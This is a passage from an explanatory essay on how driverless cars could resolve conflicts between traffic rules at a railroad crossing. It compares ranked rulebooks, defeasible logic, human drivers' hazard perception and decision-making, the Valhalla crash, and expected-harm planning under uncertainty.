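*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that take in images and text can apply several traffic rules together. Many vision-language-action models are built on such models. The benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on driving manuals and traffic codes from five countries. Each question has four images from a driving simulator and four possible answers, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right.

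The questions have five levels. Level 1 uses a single rule. Level 2 combines fixed rules, such as road signs and speed limits, and Level 3 combines rules about other road users. Level 4 combines both kinds. At Level 5 the rules conflict, usually because one requires an action that another forbids. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four models that did best at Level 5, and the averages for all 14 models.

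| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.5V | 80.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 |
| Average of six proprietary models | 81.7 | 76.2 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 40.3 |
| Average of eight open models | 67.8 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 55.5 | 32.7 |

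Thirty human drivers who answered a sample of questions from each level got over 98% right. The weakest model at Level 5 scored 25.1%, no better than guessing. Scores fell further when a scene involved more rules, and GPT-5 pro got only 34.8% of five-rule conflicts right. Errors in visual perception explain little of this, since GPT-5 pro still scored only 47.4% at Level 5 when given written descriptions of the scenes instead. Training on the benchmark's own questions helped more and, combined with some further aids, raised one small model's score from 35.0% to 60.2%.

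All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The Level 5 scores also depend on the answer key, which follows a fixed order of priority:

1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Instructions from people directing traffic
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

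Ma and colleagues cite Chinese traffic law for this order but seem to apply it to all five countries. A model that ranks the rules differently gets the question wrong even if its reasoning is sound. An AI model wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid making the safest option automatically correct. One example in those instructions gives B as the correct answer, but its explanation supports A.

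Three AI models, including GPT-5 pro, had to approve every question and its answer. Yet GPT-5 pro chose the approved answer on less than half of the Level 5 questions, even when the scenes were described in text. It may be much better at judging an answer that comes with an explanation than at finding one itself, or it may approve answers too easily. The human drivers' high scores suggest that most of the answer key is reasonable.

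### The priority list in the crossing case

To see how such a list works, suppose the lights are flashing, the passengers are aboard, and the pedestrian is standing clear beside the car. A queue blocks the way ahead and a lowered gate blocks the way back. The best action is to reverse through the gate.

A planner that followed the DriveCombo list would start with pedestrian safety. If nobody is behind the car, staying and reversing are equally safe for pedestrians. The second and third priorities don't separate them either, because there are no emergency vehicles and nobody is directing traffic. The fourth priority is traffic lights. The list doesn't mention gates, but a gate that comes down with red lights probably belongs here, or with signs, which come next. Only staying obeys the gate, so the planner would stay and the train would hit the car.

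The list fails here because it omits the passengers' safety and puts emergency exceptions last, where they can't override anything. Ma and colleagues wrote it to mark exam questions, not to control a car. The obvious repair is to put everyone's safety first, as Censi and colleagues do.

In the harder version, the pedestrian may be under the car. The rule "pedestrian safety first" then doesn't determine whether the car should move, because which action is safer for the pedestrian depends on information the car doesn't have.

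| Pedestrian | Train | Safer for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Underneath | Coming | Probably creeping off the track |
| Underneath | Not coming | Staying still |
| Clear of the car | Coming or not | No difference |

The same problem would arise if the robotaxi were empty. Only the pedestrian would be at risk, so a ranking would have no conflict between people to settle, but the planner would still need to estimate whether the pedestrian is under the vehicle and whether a train is coming.

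The passengers add a second problem. Suppose the planner estimates a 2.0% chance of further injury to the pedestrian if the car waits and 2.1% if it moves. A strict ranking that puts the pedestrian first makes the car wait, even if waiting means a train will almost certainly hit two passengers.

The engineers could treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking go in circles. Suppose that any difference of up to half a percentage point in the pedestrian's risk counts as a tie, and that the planner then compares the passengers' risk:

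| Plan | Risk to the pedestrian | Risk to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Move now | 2.8% | 10% |
| Wait four seconds | 2.4% | 20% |
| Wait eight seconds | 2.0% | 30% |

Moving now beats waiting four seconds because the two plans count as tied on risk to the pedestrian, and moving now is safer for the passengers. Waiting four seconds beats waiting eight for the same reason. But waiting eight seconds beats moving now because it lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.8 points, which is too much to count as a tie. Every plan therefore loses to one of the others.

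Putting everyone's safety into one rule avoids the circle, but the trade-off between the pedestrian and the passengers then depends on that rule's score, and the ranking no longer helps. A score based on kinetic energy can also misjudge harm. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if the woman in the Cruise collision reached the car's speed both times, the dragging at up to 7.7 miles an hour would count as only about a sixth of the impact at 18.6. Rolling slowly over someone can crush them while transferring almost no kinetic energy, so a planner that minimised this score might roll over a person at half a metre per second instead of bumping them at walking pace.

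### Finer rules, changing orders and exceptions

Defenders of ranked rules have three good replies. The simplest is that engineers could write more specific rules, replacing "pedestrian safety" with separate rules against crushing a person, dragging a person and leaving a person in front of a train. Each rule could have its own score, which would fix the problem with kinetic energy.

Ranked rules take a lot of work to check. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups leaves 66 pairs of groups to rank, but rules within the same group can still conflict.

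Adding a rule is also risky. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule at the bottom of the ranking leaves every earlier strict preference between two outcomes unchanged. But a rule about crushing people has to go near the top, where it can reverse choices that the engineers have already tested. Rewording an existing rule can also change the car's choices. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the preferred path changed in 69 comparisons.

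The second reply is to let the order depend on context. Staying still could rank first after most collisions, and clearing the track when the lights are flashing. This suits the crossing case much better than one order for every road. Grouping also keeps the number of orders manageable, since seven groups have only 5,040 strict orders.

However, the software then has to recognise the context correctly. If the crossing lights came on by mistake, the car would switch to the wrong order of rules and might drive over someone when no train was coming. The engineers also have to test every order and every change between them, such as when the lights start flashing while the car is waiting for remote staff.

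The third reply is to use a logic with built-in exceptions. In defeasible logic, most rules hold unless a stronger rule defeats them, and engineers specify which rule is stronger. Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions. It can also express contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to get off a track after stopping on it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites a model of Queensland's overtaking rules in this logic.

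In the crossing case, the engineers might write three rules:

1. If the car has hit someone, it must stay still.
2. If the car is on a track and the lights are flashing, it must move off.
3. If someone may be underneath, the car must stay still.

The second rule overrides the first, and the third overrides the second. If the pedestrian is standing clear and the lights are flashing, the car must move. If the pedestrian may be under the car, it must stay, even with a train ten seconds away. To correct that, the engineers would need a fourth rule for a train that is almost certain to arrive, and perhaps a fifth for passengers who can't get out. If they forget to specify which of the first two rules is stronger, the logic avoids a contradiction by deriving neither duty, which leaves the car without an instruction.

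This approach makes exceptions explicit, and software can search for conflicts that nobody has resolved. But each condition has to be either true or false, so someone must set the probability above which the condition that a person "may be underneath" counts as true. Setting that threshold requires the same weighing of risks that the rules were meant to replace.

The car also has to keep updating its rules as it drives. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of roadworks where temporary signs change the speed limits. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how hard it can be just to recognise that different rules apply.

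### Limits on a learned planner

Ranked rules can still be useful alongside a learned planner, even if they can't make every decision. The planner can propose several paths, and a separate program can score them against hand-written rules and reject the worst. Censi and colleagues put safety rules at the top and learn some of the lower ones from data, such as how much room local drivers leave around an obstacle. A learned preference can decide only between paths that the higher rules leave open.

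They claim that this protects safety even if someone deliberately corrupts the training data for the lower rules. That is plausible only if the car's perception is accurate. If the tracking software has lost track of a pedestrian who fell below the bonnet, a path over that person gets a perfect safety score.

Formal proofs can provide some of these checks. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its proven model to check whether a simulated car behaves as the model requires. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* keeps the rules in a separate system that advises the car's software, which can be proprietary and opaque. Engineers could then change a rule without retraining the planner, although the advice only helps if the planner follows it.

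For railroad crossings, the most useful limit applies before the car enters. California's rule against entering without enough room on the far side is easy to check, and a car that wrongly refuses to enter usually has only a short wait. Engineers could also cap the car's speed after a collision at half a metre per second until it has located the pedestrian, which would reduce the damage if moving was the wrong decision. An absolute ban on moving would be worse, because it would also prevent the car from escaping a train.

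Ranked rules also help investigators, who can recompute each rule's score from the car's records after an incident and see which rule decided the outcome. For example, they might find that a car broke a gate because preventing harm to people ranked above preventing damage to property.

But these explanations depend on the exact wording of the rules. When Chang and colleagues changed how they classified nearby vehicles as in front or to the side, the preferred path changed in only 23 comparisons, but the deciding rule changed in 251. Two rulebooks can therefore lead to nearly the same choices with different explanations, so investigators need the precise definition of every rule as well as the order.

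## How human drivers decide in seconds

Human drivers rely first on anticipation, which often keeps them out of an emergency. When that fails, they have to notice that something is wrong and find an action that works in the seconds before a crash. None could work through a ranked list of rules in that time, and few could write one out at all. Psychologists have studied how drivers anticipate hazards, notice them and choose a response, though mostly in situations far more ordinary than the crossing case.

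### Anticipating hazards

Hazard perception is the ability to spot a dangerous situation on the road as it develops. In a typical test, people watch videos of driving and press a button when they detect a hazard. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* reports a test that novice and experienced drivers took inside a brain scanner. On average, the novices responded after 3.58 seconds and the experienced drivers after 1.32 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 30 metres in the 2.26 seconds between those responses. The gap may be smaller or larger on the road, because someone in a scanner has no car to control.

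Many other studies have found that young novices respond more slowly, though *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* notes some exceptions. It adds that slow responses among novices are associated with crashes, so the tests probably measure something that matters in real driving.

*Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites several studies in which novice drivers looked at a hazard as quickly as experienced drivers did, but then took longer to respond. The delay seems to come from judging how dangerous the hazard is.

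According to *Self-explaining roads*, experienced drivers also adapt their scanning to the type of road, while novices tend to scan every road in the same way. In one experiment it describes, all the drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only the experienced ones looked at inconspicuous things that were crucial to driving. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* attributes this skill to memory, since experienced drivers can interpret cues from similar situations they have met before.

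In the crossing case, an experienced driver might notice that the pedestrian is hurrying and hasn't looked round, and wait before the rails until the pedestrian has crossed. This takes a few seconds and prevents the conflict. The Cruise car, by contrast, sped up while a woman was still crossing in front of it. But a driver can anticipate trouble only if there is some visible sign of it, and a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked van may give none.

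### Surprise and response time

Crash investigators have traditionally treated response time as a property of the driver. In 2000, the psychologist Marc Green proposed standard values of about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion.

Engström and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue that response time depends heavily on the situation. In experiments where the car ahead brakes, average response times range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and most of that variation comes from how closely the drivers were following. It is also often unclear when to start measuring. If the car ahead brakes for a red light, the driver behind expects it and may already be slowing down.

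Their solution is to time the driver's response from the first sign that contradicts what the driver expects. One measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the driver had assigned to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, an event the driver thought 90% likely scores 0.15, and one they thought 1% likely scores 6.6. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops measures of this kind for real traffic. As surprising evidence builds up, the driver's belief shifts from "that car will carry on" to "that car is stopping", and the driver acts when the new belief is strong enough.

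Engström and colleagues tested a simple version of this on 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes. The recordings came from an American study in which more than 3,000 people drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Two analysts marked the first surprising sign in each video. They also marked the moment when the closing became obvious, which they defined as the image of the car ahead expanding at 0.05 radians per second. The time between those two moments is the ramp-up time, and the best-fitting line was:

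response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The predicted response time is about 0.9 seconds if a conflict takes half a second to become obvious, and about 2.0 seconds if it takes three. Green's 1.25 seconds is too long for the first case and too short for the second.

The sample is small and includes only rear-end conflicts. The analysts also had to decide what would have surprised each driver, and the researchers chose the 0.05 threshold partly because it made the line fit better. So the pattern is more believable than the exact numbers.

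A wider group of models supports the pattern. In an evidence accumulation model, a running total of evidence, D, changes over each short interval dt by:

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and σ dW is random noise. The simulated driver acts when D reaches a boundary. Lowering the boundary makes responses faster but less accurate, with more false alarms.

Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed delay or a simple threshold, but accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data, and 23 had at least one of the reviewers as a co-author. The reviewers also note that Engström and colleagues fitted their own accumulation model only to response times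 generated from the straight line, so that fit adds little independent support.

Drivers have difficulty judging a train's approach from the expansion of its image. For an object of width w approaching head-on at speed v from distance d, the image expands at roughly wv/d². The image of a car 1.8 metres wide, closing at 5 metres per second, expands at 0.05 radians per second when the car is about 13 metres away, or 2.7 seconds before impact. The image of a train three metres wide, travelling at 55 miles an hour, reaches the same rate at about 38 metres, or 1.6 seconds before impact. Drivers can detect slower expansion, and the train also has headlights and a horn, but someone who looks along the track and waits until the train is obviously getting closer will wait too long.

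In the crossing case, the collision is abrupt, so the driver will probably brake quickly. The crossing lights start a few seconds later, when the driver is probably looking for the pedestrian. One model in the review by Bontje and colleagues fits real crashes and near-crashes better when it gives evidence less weight while the driver is looking away from the road. If that also applies to warning lights, several seconds of the warning time could pass before the driver notices them.

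### Recognising a workable action

Response-time models are better at explaining when a driver acts than what the driver does. Many include only one possible action, usually braking. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the simulated driver makes a new plan when enough surprise has built up, instead of carrying out a preset response.

The psychologist Gary Klein offered an account of how people find a plan so quickly. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at real incidents. In about four-fifths of the decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the first action that seemed workable. Klein had expected them to compare at least two options.

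Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. A commander who recognises the type of situation knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action, and adjusts it or tries another if they foresee a problem. They consider options one at a time and stop at the first that will do, even if a better one exists.

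In one of Klein's examples, a rescue team had to lift a semiconscious woman off the metal supports of a road sign below an overpass. The officer in charge imagined using one kind of harness, saw that it wouldn't work, and rejected a second for similar reasons. He then thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, imagined each step of the lift, and gave the order. The belt was too big for her and she slipped out of it, but another firefighter caught her. Imagining an action first helps people find problems, but only the ones they think to check for.

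The account rests largely on people's memories of their own decisions, which may make those decisions seem more orderly than they were. Fire commanders also have far more practice at emergencies than drivers do. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that people can trust it only where situations follow regular patterns and they have had a good chance to learn those patterns. Ordinary traffic meets both conditions, but no driver has had practice at handling a collision on a railroad track.

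### What a driver already knows

A driver in the crossing case would still have useful knowledge that no driving lesson covers. People learn in their first year that things continue to exist when out of sight, so the driver knows that a person who was hit and has vanished may be under the car. The driver also knows that a train can't swerve, that passengers can walk and will need a shout to get out, and that a sleeping passenger needs to be shaken awake.

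A human driver can also get out and look. Getting out, walking to the front corner, looking under the car and getting back in might take 12 seconds. If the driver gets out as soon as the lights start flashing, that leaves eight seconds of the 20-second minimum warning. That is plenty of time to pull off the track if the pedestrian is standing clear, but only just enough to creep four metres if the pedestrian is under the car. A passenger could save some time by looking while the driver stays at the wheel.

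The driver can do all this by combining ordinary facts about people, cars and trains, perhaps for the first time, without a rule about railroad crossings. That is the best reason to think a person could handle the crossing case well, but it shows only that the driver has the necessary knowledge. The driver still has to think of it within a few seconds of hitting someone.

### Reactions and choices

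A driver's action in an emergency is a choice only if the driver is aware of at least two options and would have acted differently had the stakes been different. A driver who slams on the brakes in fright and hits an obstacle may never have considered the other lane, and would have braked whatever was in it. Braking this way is a practised reaction, loosely called a reflex, though people often describe the driver as having chosen to hit the obstacle.

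In a 1994 review for the University of Michigan, Lisa Adams concluded that drivers who meet an obstacle are more likely to brake than to steer, even when steering would work better. Crash records probably exaggerate this pattern, because a driver who steers clear has no crash to report.

Braking is often the right reaction at low speed. The distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it. If a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and accelerate sideways at 5, then at 10 metres per second it needs about 6 metres to stop and 9 to swerve two metres to the side. At 30 metres per second it needs about 56 metres to stop but only 27 to swerve. A driver used to city streets will therefore tend to brake on a freeway even when swerving into a clear lane would be better.

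Researchers can model the choice between braking and steering by giving each action its own boundary. Bontje and colleagues describe one such model that reproduced drivers' steering choices when the car ahead braked, but not when another vehicle cut in.

Researchers use virtual reality to study drivers' moral choices because they cannot stage real crashes. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of fog, usually one in each lane but sometimes in only one lane. They included objects, animals, adults, children and groups. Participants used the arrow keys to choose which to hit, and had either one or four seconds to decide.

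| Measure | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Choices that a model with one value per obstacle predicted correctly | 91.6% | 80.8% |

Hitting something when the other lane was empty was almost certainly a mistake. Each condition had only about 100 such trials, so the error rates represent roughly three and twelve mistakes. The choices were also significantly less consistent under time pressure, and the researchers think the extra mistakes explain much of this inconsistency. So the participants may have had the same priorities in both conditions but acted on them less reliably when they had one second to decide.

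Participants tended to stay in their lane when they had four seconds and the two obstacles were of similar value. In the fitted model, they had about a 62% chance of staying if they valued the two equally. The tendency disappeared when they had one second, so the extra errors weren't simply failures to move in time.

More time can also change what people prefer. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants had either eight seconds or three minutes to respond to written dilemmas. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, participants with eight seconds were less willing to sacrifice one person to save more people.

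The way researchers present a dilemma can also affect how people respond. In another study that Sütfeld and colleagues describe, about 10% of participants approved of pushing the person when they read about it, but up to 70% did so in virtual reality. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that answers to written dilemmas can also depend on the wording. Traffic dilemmas seem less sensitive to presentation. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a later comparison by Sütfeld's group, found broadly the same choices in text and virtual reality, but could not settle whether a realistic setting makes people more or less inclined to do nothing.

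These experiments remove much of what makes a real emergency hard. The participants in the 2017 experiment knew that a choice was coming, had practised the controls and could see what was in each lane. They also couldn't brake. Real drivers first have to get over their surprise, which takes more than 0.6 seconds even in the most abrupt conflict, according to the formula from Engström and colleagues. With one second left, many drivers would not have time to choose.

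In the crossing case, the driver is probably just reacting when they brake after the collision. Once the car has stopped, they have perhaps 20 seconds to choose whether to move it again, so it is reasonable to expect more of them then than at the moment of the collision. The virtual drivers' tendency to stay in their lane suggests that a real driver might leave the car where it is when the two risks seem similar.

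### The 2015 crash in Valhalla, New York

On 3 February 2015, a driver at a crossing in Valhalla, north of New York City, drove into the path of a train despite having more than the minimum warning time. The NTSB's *Highway-Railroad Grade Crossing Collision* (2017) reconstructs what happened from recorder data and witness accounts.

It was dark, and the driver, a 49-year-old woman alone in an SUV, didn't know the road. A crash nearby had probably diverted her onto it. Traffic was inching forward, and she stopped past the stop line, just short of the track. The lights began to flash 39 seconds before the train arrived. The gate arm started to descend four seconds later and came down on the back of the SUV.

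The driver behind her reversed about a car's length and expected her to do the same. Instead she got out, walked slowly to the back of the SUV and touched the gate arm. She looked at the other driver, who waved at her to back up. She then got back in, paused and drove forward onto the track. The train's engineer had braked about 260 feet away, and the train hit the SUV at 51 miles an hour. She and five of the train's passengers died. The collision tore up the electrified rail beside the track, and the rail broke through the floor of the first carriage.

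The gate arm was fully down 26 seconds before the train arrived, which was enough time for the driver to walk well clear. She might also have reversed through the arm, which was designed to break away, but it isn't certain how much room the other driver had left her. The San Diego robotaxi escaped in much the same way.

The official finding is that she moved onto the track "for undetermined reasons". The investigators ruled out alcohol, drugs, fatigue and phone use, but they could not rule out that she had selected the wrong gear. She had owned the car for about three months, and its lever moved down for forward and up for reverse. The train had been sounding its horn for about 17 seconds, but in tests the horn was audible inside a similar SUV only for the last four.

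The board's acting chairman, Robert Sumwalt, thought she probably didn't realise she was near a railroad. She seemed calm and touched the gate arm as if unsure what it was. The driver behind her told investigators that he hadn't realised how close he was to the gates.

If Sumwalt was right, the impact surprised her and she mistook it for a more common kind of event. In a slow queue, a bump from behind usually means that another car has touched yours, and drivers normally get out to check. The Cruise car's software made a similar mistake when it classified a person under the car as a side impact and pulled over, a response suited to that more common kind of contact.

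Another board member, Earl Weener, agreed that she may not have realised how close she was to the track. But he thought the NTSB was speculating when it found that the gate arm had probably distracted her and that getting out had contributed to the crash by using up time. He considered this only one of many possible scenarios. For example, she might have got out to see how close she was to the track, then driven forward because the queue had cleared. He also argued that if she couldn't move the car at once, getting out was correct, as long as she then walked away. At a crossing, getting out to look can give a driver vital information, but it can also use up the time needed to escape.

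### How well people judge such cases

People can respond flexibly to an emergency without instructions written for it. In Valhalla, the driver behind checked his mirror, made room and tried to direct a stranger with hand signals. In Phoenix, the robotaxi's passenger got out as a train approached.

How often drivers make the right decision is much harder to measure. American railroads report crossing collisions to the Federal Railroad Administration on a form that records whether the vehicle was moving, stopped, stalled or trapped, but a driver who gets off the track in time doesn't appear in these reports. The roughly 2,000 incidents a year therefore include almost none of the escapes, so they can't give a success rate for drivers who stop on a track. They also include drivers who tried to beat the train, whose mistake came before they reached the track.

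The experiments suggest that people know more than they can use under pressure. The 30 drivers who took the DriveCombo test answered over 98% of its questions correctly, including those in which traffic rules conflict. In virtual reality, people with one second to act hit an obstacle about one time in eight when the other lane was empty. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a driver's test answers are a poor guide to what that driver will do in an emergency.

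Drivers also react differently from one another. At Valhalla, one driver backed away from the gate while the other drove towards the train, though only one had the gate arm on her car. One advantage of this variation is that drivers don't all make the same mistake, whereas a fault in a robotaxi's software can repeat in every car in the fleet.

Practice is unlikely to help much. At one crossing incident per 1.6 billion miles, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would have one about every 120,000 years. Almost nobody faces a second incident, and someone who survives the first by luck may conclude that they judged well. Other drivers could learn from a driver's mistakes, but only if someone teaches them. Weener pointed out that breakaway gates help trapped drivers only if the drivers know they can drive through them, and he wondered whether enough drivers are told.

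## Choosing by expected harm when the facts are uncertain

A human driver or driverless car that hits someone on a railroad track has no rule to follow and no practice at anything similar. To choose sensibly anyway, the driver or system has to estimate how likely each possible situation is, including the parts it can't see, predict what each action would lead to, and compare the harms. It should also favour actions that gain information or keep other actions available, because the facts may become clearer within seconds. People do this roughly and mostly without noticing, but an automated driving system needs numerical estimates of the probabilities and harms.

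### Expected harm and partial information

The expected harm of an action is the sum of the harms of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

E(a) = Σ P(o | a) × H(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the car takes action a, and H(o) is the harm in that outcome. An action with a 10% chance of killing one person, and no other risk, has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths.

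This formula compares single actions, but a car takes many in a row and learns something after each. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. As *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) explains, the system gets only noisy observations of the true state of the world. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and follows a policy that assigns an action to each belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, which *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (2024) writes as:

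E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

R is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and harm counts as a negative reward. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. In the crossing case, the state includes where the pedestrian is and whether a train is coming. The actions include holding still, unlocking the doors, creeping forward and reversing.

Discounting future harm is risky in an emergency. If an engineer sets γ at 0.95 per second, a death 20 seconds from now counts only 36% as much as a death now, so the planner would give far too little weight to the danger of waiting for the train.

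*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) applies the method to a crosswalk that is partly hidden from the car. In its planner, the penalty is 5 for driving fast past the blocked view and orders of magnitude larger for a collision, so slowing down can be the better choice even though there may be no pedestrian.

### When moving becomes better than staying

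Suppose two passengers are aboard and can't get out. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is under the car, and q the probability that a train arrives before anyone moves the car some other way, for example after rescuers free the pedestrian. The harm values below are illustrative. A death counts as 1 and an injury as a fraction of that.

- If a train hits the car, the expected harm to the two passengers together is L = 1.
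- If a train hits the car with the pedestrian underneath, the harm to the pedestrian is s = 1.
- If the car drives forward with the pedestrian underneath, the harm to the pedestrian is m = 0.5.

Staying has an expected harm of q(L + ps), because the train would strike a person underneath as well as the passengers. Moving has an expected harm of pm. The two are equal when:

p = qL / (m − qs)

With these values, the break-even value of p is q / (0.5 − q). Staying is better when p is above it, and moving is better when p is below it. Once q reaches 25%, moving is at least as good even if the pedestrian is certainly underneath. If an engineer forgot that the train would also hit the pedestrian, the calculated break-even value at q = 25% would be only 50%, and the car would wrongly stay whenever p was higher.

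The calculation leaves out people on the train. Five of them died in the Valhalla crash, so including them would favour moving somewhat more.

The table gives the break-even value of p for several values of q. The third column covers the case where reversing moves the wheels away from the pedestrian, which lowers m from 0.5 to 0.2. The last column covers the case where the passengers have left the car, so L is zero.

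| Chance that a train arrives first (q) | Passengers aboard, drive forward | Passengers aboard, reverse | Passengers out, drive forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 11% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 67% | Always move | 0% |
| 60% | Always move | Always move | Always move |

A value of 0% means the car should stay if there is any chance that someone is underneath. With a 5% chance of a train, the car should drive forward only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 11%, but it can reverse if that chance is up to 33%.

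Flashing lights usually mean that q is far above 60%, so on these numbers the car should move even with someone underneath it. When the lights are off, q is very low, partly because the car can still leave if they start flashing. The choice is harder when q is between these extremes, either because a light-rail control centre may be able to hold the train or because the lights may have been flashing for so long that a malfunction is likely.

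In these cases, one more check can greatly reduce expected harm. Suppose q is 10% and p is 30%. Staying has an expected harm of 0.13 and moving 0.15, so the car should stay. Now suppose the car can first check a camera low on its side, which detects a person underneath 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the check finds someone, p rises to 79% and the car should stay. If it finds nobody, p falls to about 5% and the car should move. Averaged over both results, the expected harm is 0.076, compared with 0.13 for staying without checking.

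The check therefore reduces expected harm by 0.054, which is its value of information. It is worth making unless the delay adds more than that. If q were 60%, the same check couldn't change the decision to move, so it could only help the car choose a direction and speed.

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) models human drivers in a similar way. It separates an action's pragmatic value, such as progress along the road, from its epistemic value, the information it provides. In one simulation, a pedestrian may be hidden ahead, and driving forward provides both progress and a better view. In the crossing case, driving forward might crush the person the car is trying to find, so the car has to get its information while standing still.

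### Using the warning time

Moving three or four metres might take the car out of the train's path, but suppose it drives 8 metres to leave room for error. Accelerating from rest at 2 metres per second squared, it needs √(2 × 8 / 2), or about 2.8 seconds. With 20 seconds of warning and a five-second safety margin, the car has about 12 seconds to look for the pedestrian, ask for help and let the passengers out.

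Much of the conflict can disappear in that time. If the car finds the pedestrian standing clear, it can drive off. If the passengers get out, the expected harm is qp if the car stays and 0.5p if it moves, so p no longer affects the choice. The car should move if a train is more than 50% likely and otherwise stay, and either way it does what is best for the pedestrian.

European law already provides for some of what is needed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires that passengers have a way to get out of a stationary driverless car in an emergency. After the car makes an emergency stop, an on-board or remote operator may request a move to a better place nearby at up to 6 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the car covers 8 metres in just under five seconds.

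The order of actions matters because some of them rule out others. The car can unlock its doors and still drive away. But a passenger who is halfway out keeps it from leaving for several seconds, so the car should tell people to get out only if they are likely to finish in time. Staying still leaves every other action available for a while.

The slow movements that are safest for a person under the vehicle also have to start earliest. Creeping four metres forward at half a metre per second takes eight of the 15 seconds available, which leaves seven to look for a person. Reversing across the full width of the track, perhaps six metres, takes 12 seconds at the same speed and leaves three. If the planner allots 12 seconds to looking, the vehicle may detect the pedestrian too late to move gently.

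One solution is a contingency plan, which branches according to what the car observes later. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (2022) uses this approach for driving in general. In the crossing case, the car might hold still for seven seconds and look. If the pedestrian may still be underneath, the car would then creep forward. If the pedestrian is clear but a passenger is getting out, it would wait up to five more seconds.

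Acting early prevents most such dilemmas, but not all of them. In the Cruise collision, another driver knocked a woman into the robotaxi's path less than a second before it hit her. Some people in the industry still think that acting early removes these dilemmas altogether. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) quotes David Twohig, a former Waymo manager, as saying that engineers design self-driving cars never to face a trolley problem, because the cars never react too late.

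The car may also have no time to look longer. The lights may already have been flashing for 15 seconds when the car stops, or they may fail to give the required warning. If someone really is underneath the car while the passengers are trapped, looking longer would only confirm this, and the car would still have to weigh the harms to different people.

### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, connect this weighing to two traditions in ethics. Giving each undesirable result a penalty and choosing the path with the lowest total resembles consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. A planner can also treat some results as constraints that no path may violate, which resembles an ethics of duties.

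In this framework, a dilemma is a problem in which no path satisfies every constraint. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the planner enforces whenever the car can satisfy it and otherwise replaces with a very high penalty. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the lane. The car stops behind it and can't continue if the lane boundaries are hard constraints, but can go around it if they are soft.

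Gerdes and Thornton propose that a car should give first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. They doubt that detailed estimates of injury are worthwhile when the car may not classify an object correctly. They prefer a duty not to start a collision over a duty to prevent all harm, so that a car would not have to sacrifice itself in an accident that didn't involve it.

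This works well on ordinary roads, but in the crossing case it has the same problem as other strict rankings: any chance of hitting the pedestrian would keep the car in front of the train. Soft constraints can avoid this only if the planner multiplies each cost by its probability, which means calculating expected harm again. Gerdes and Thornton also warn that when one cost is many orders of magnitude larger than another, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands.

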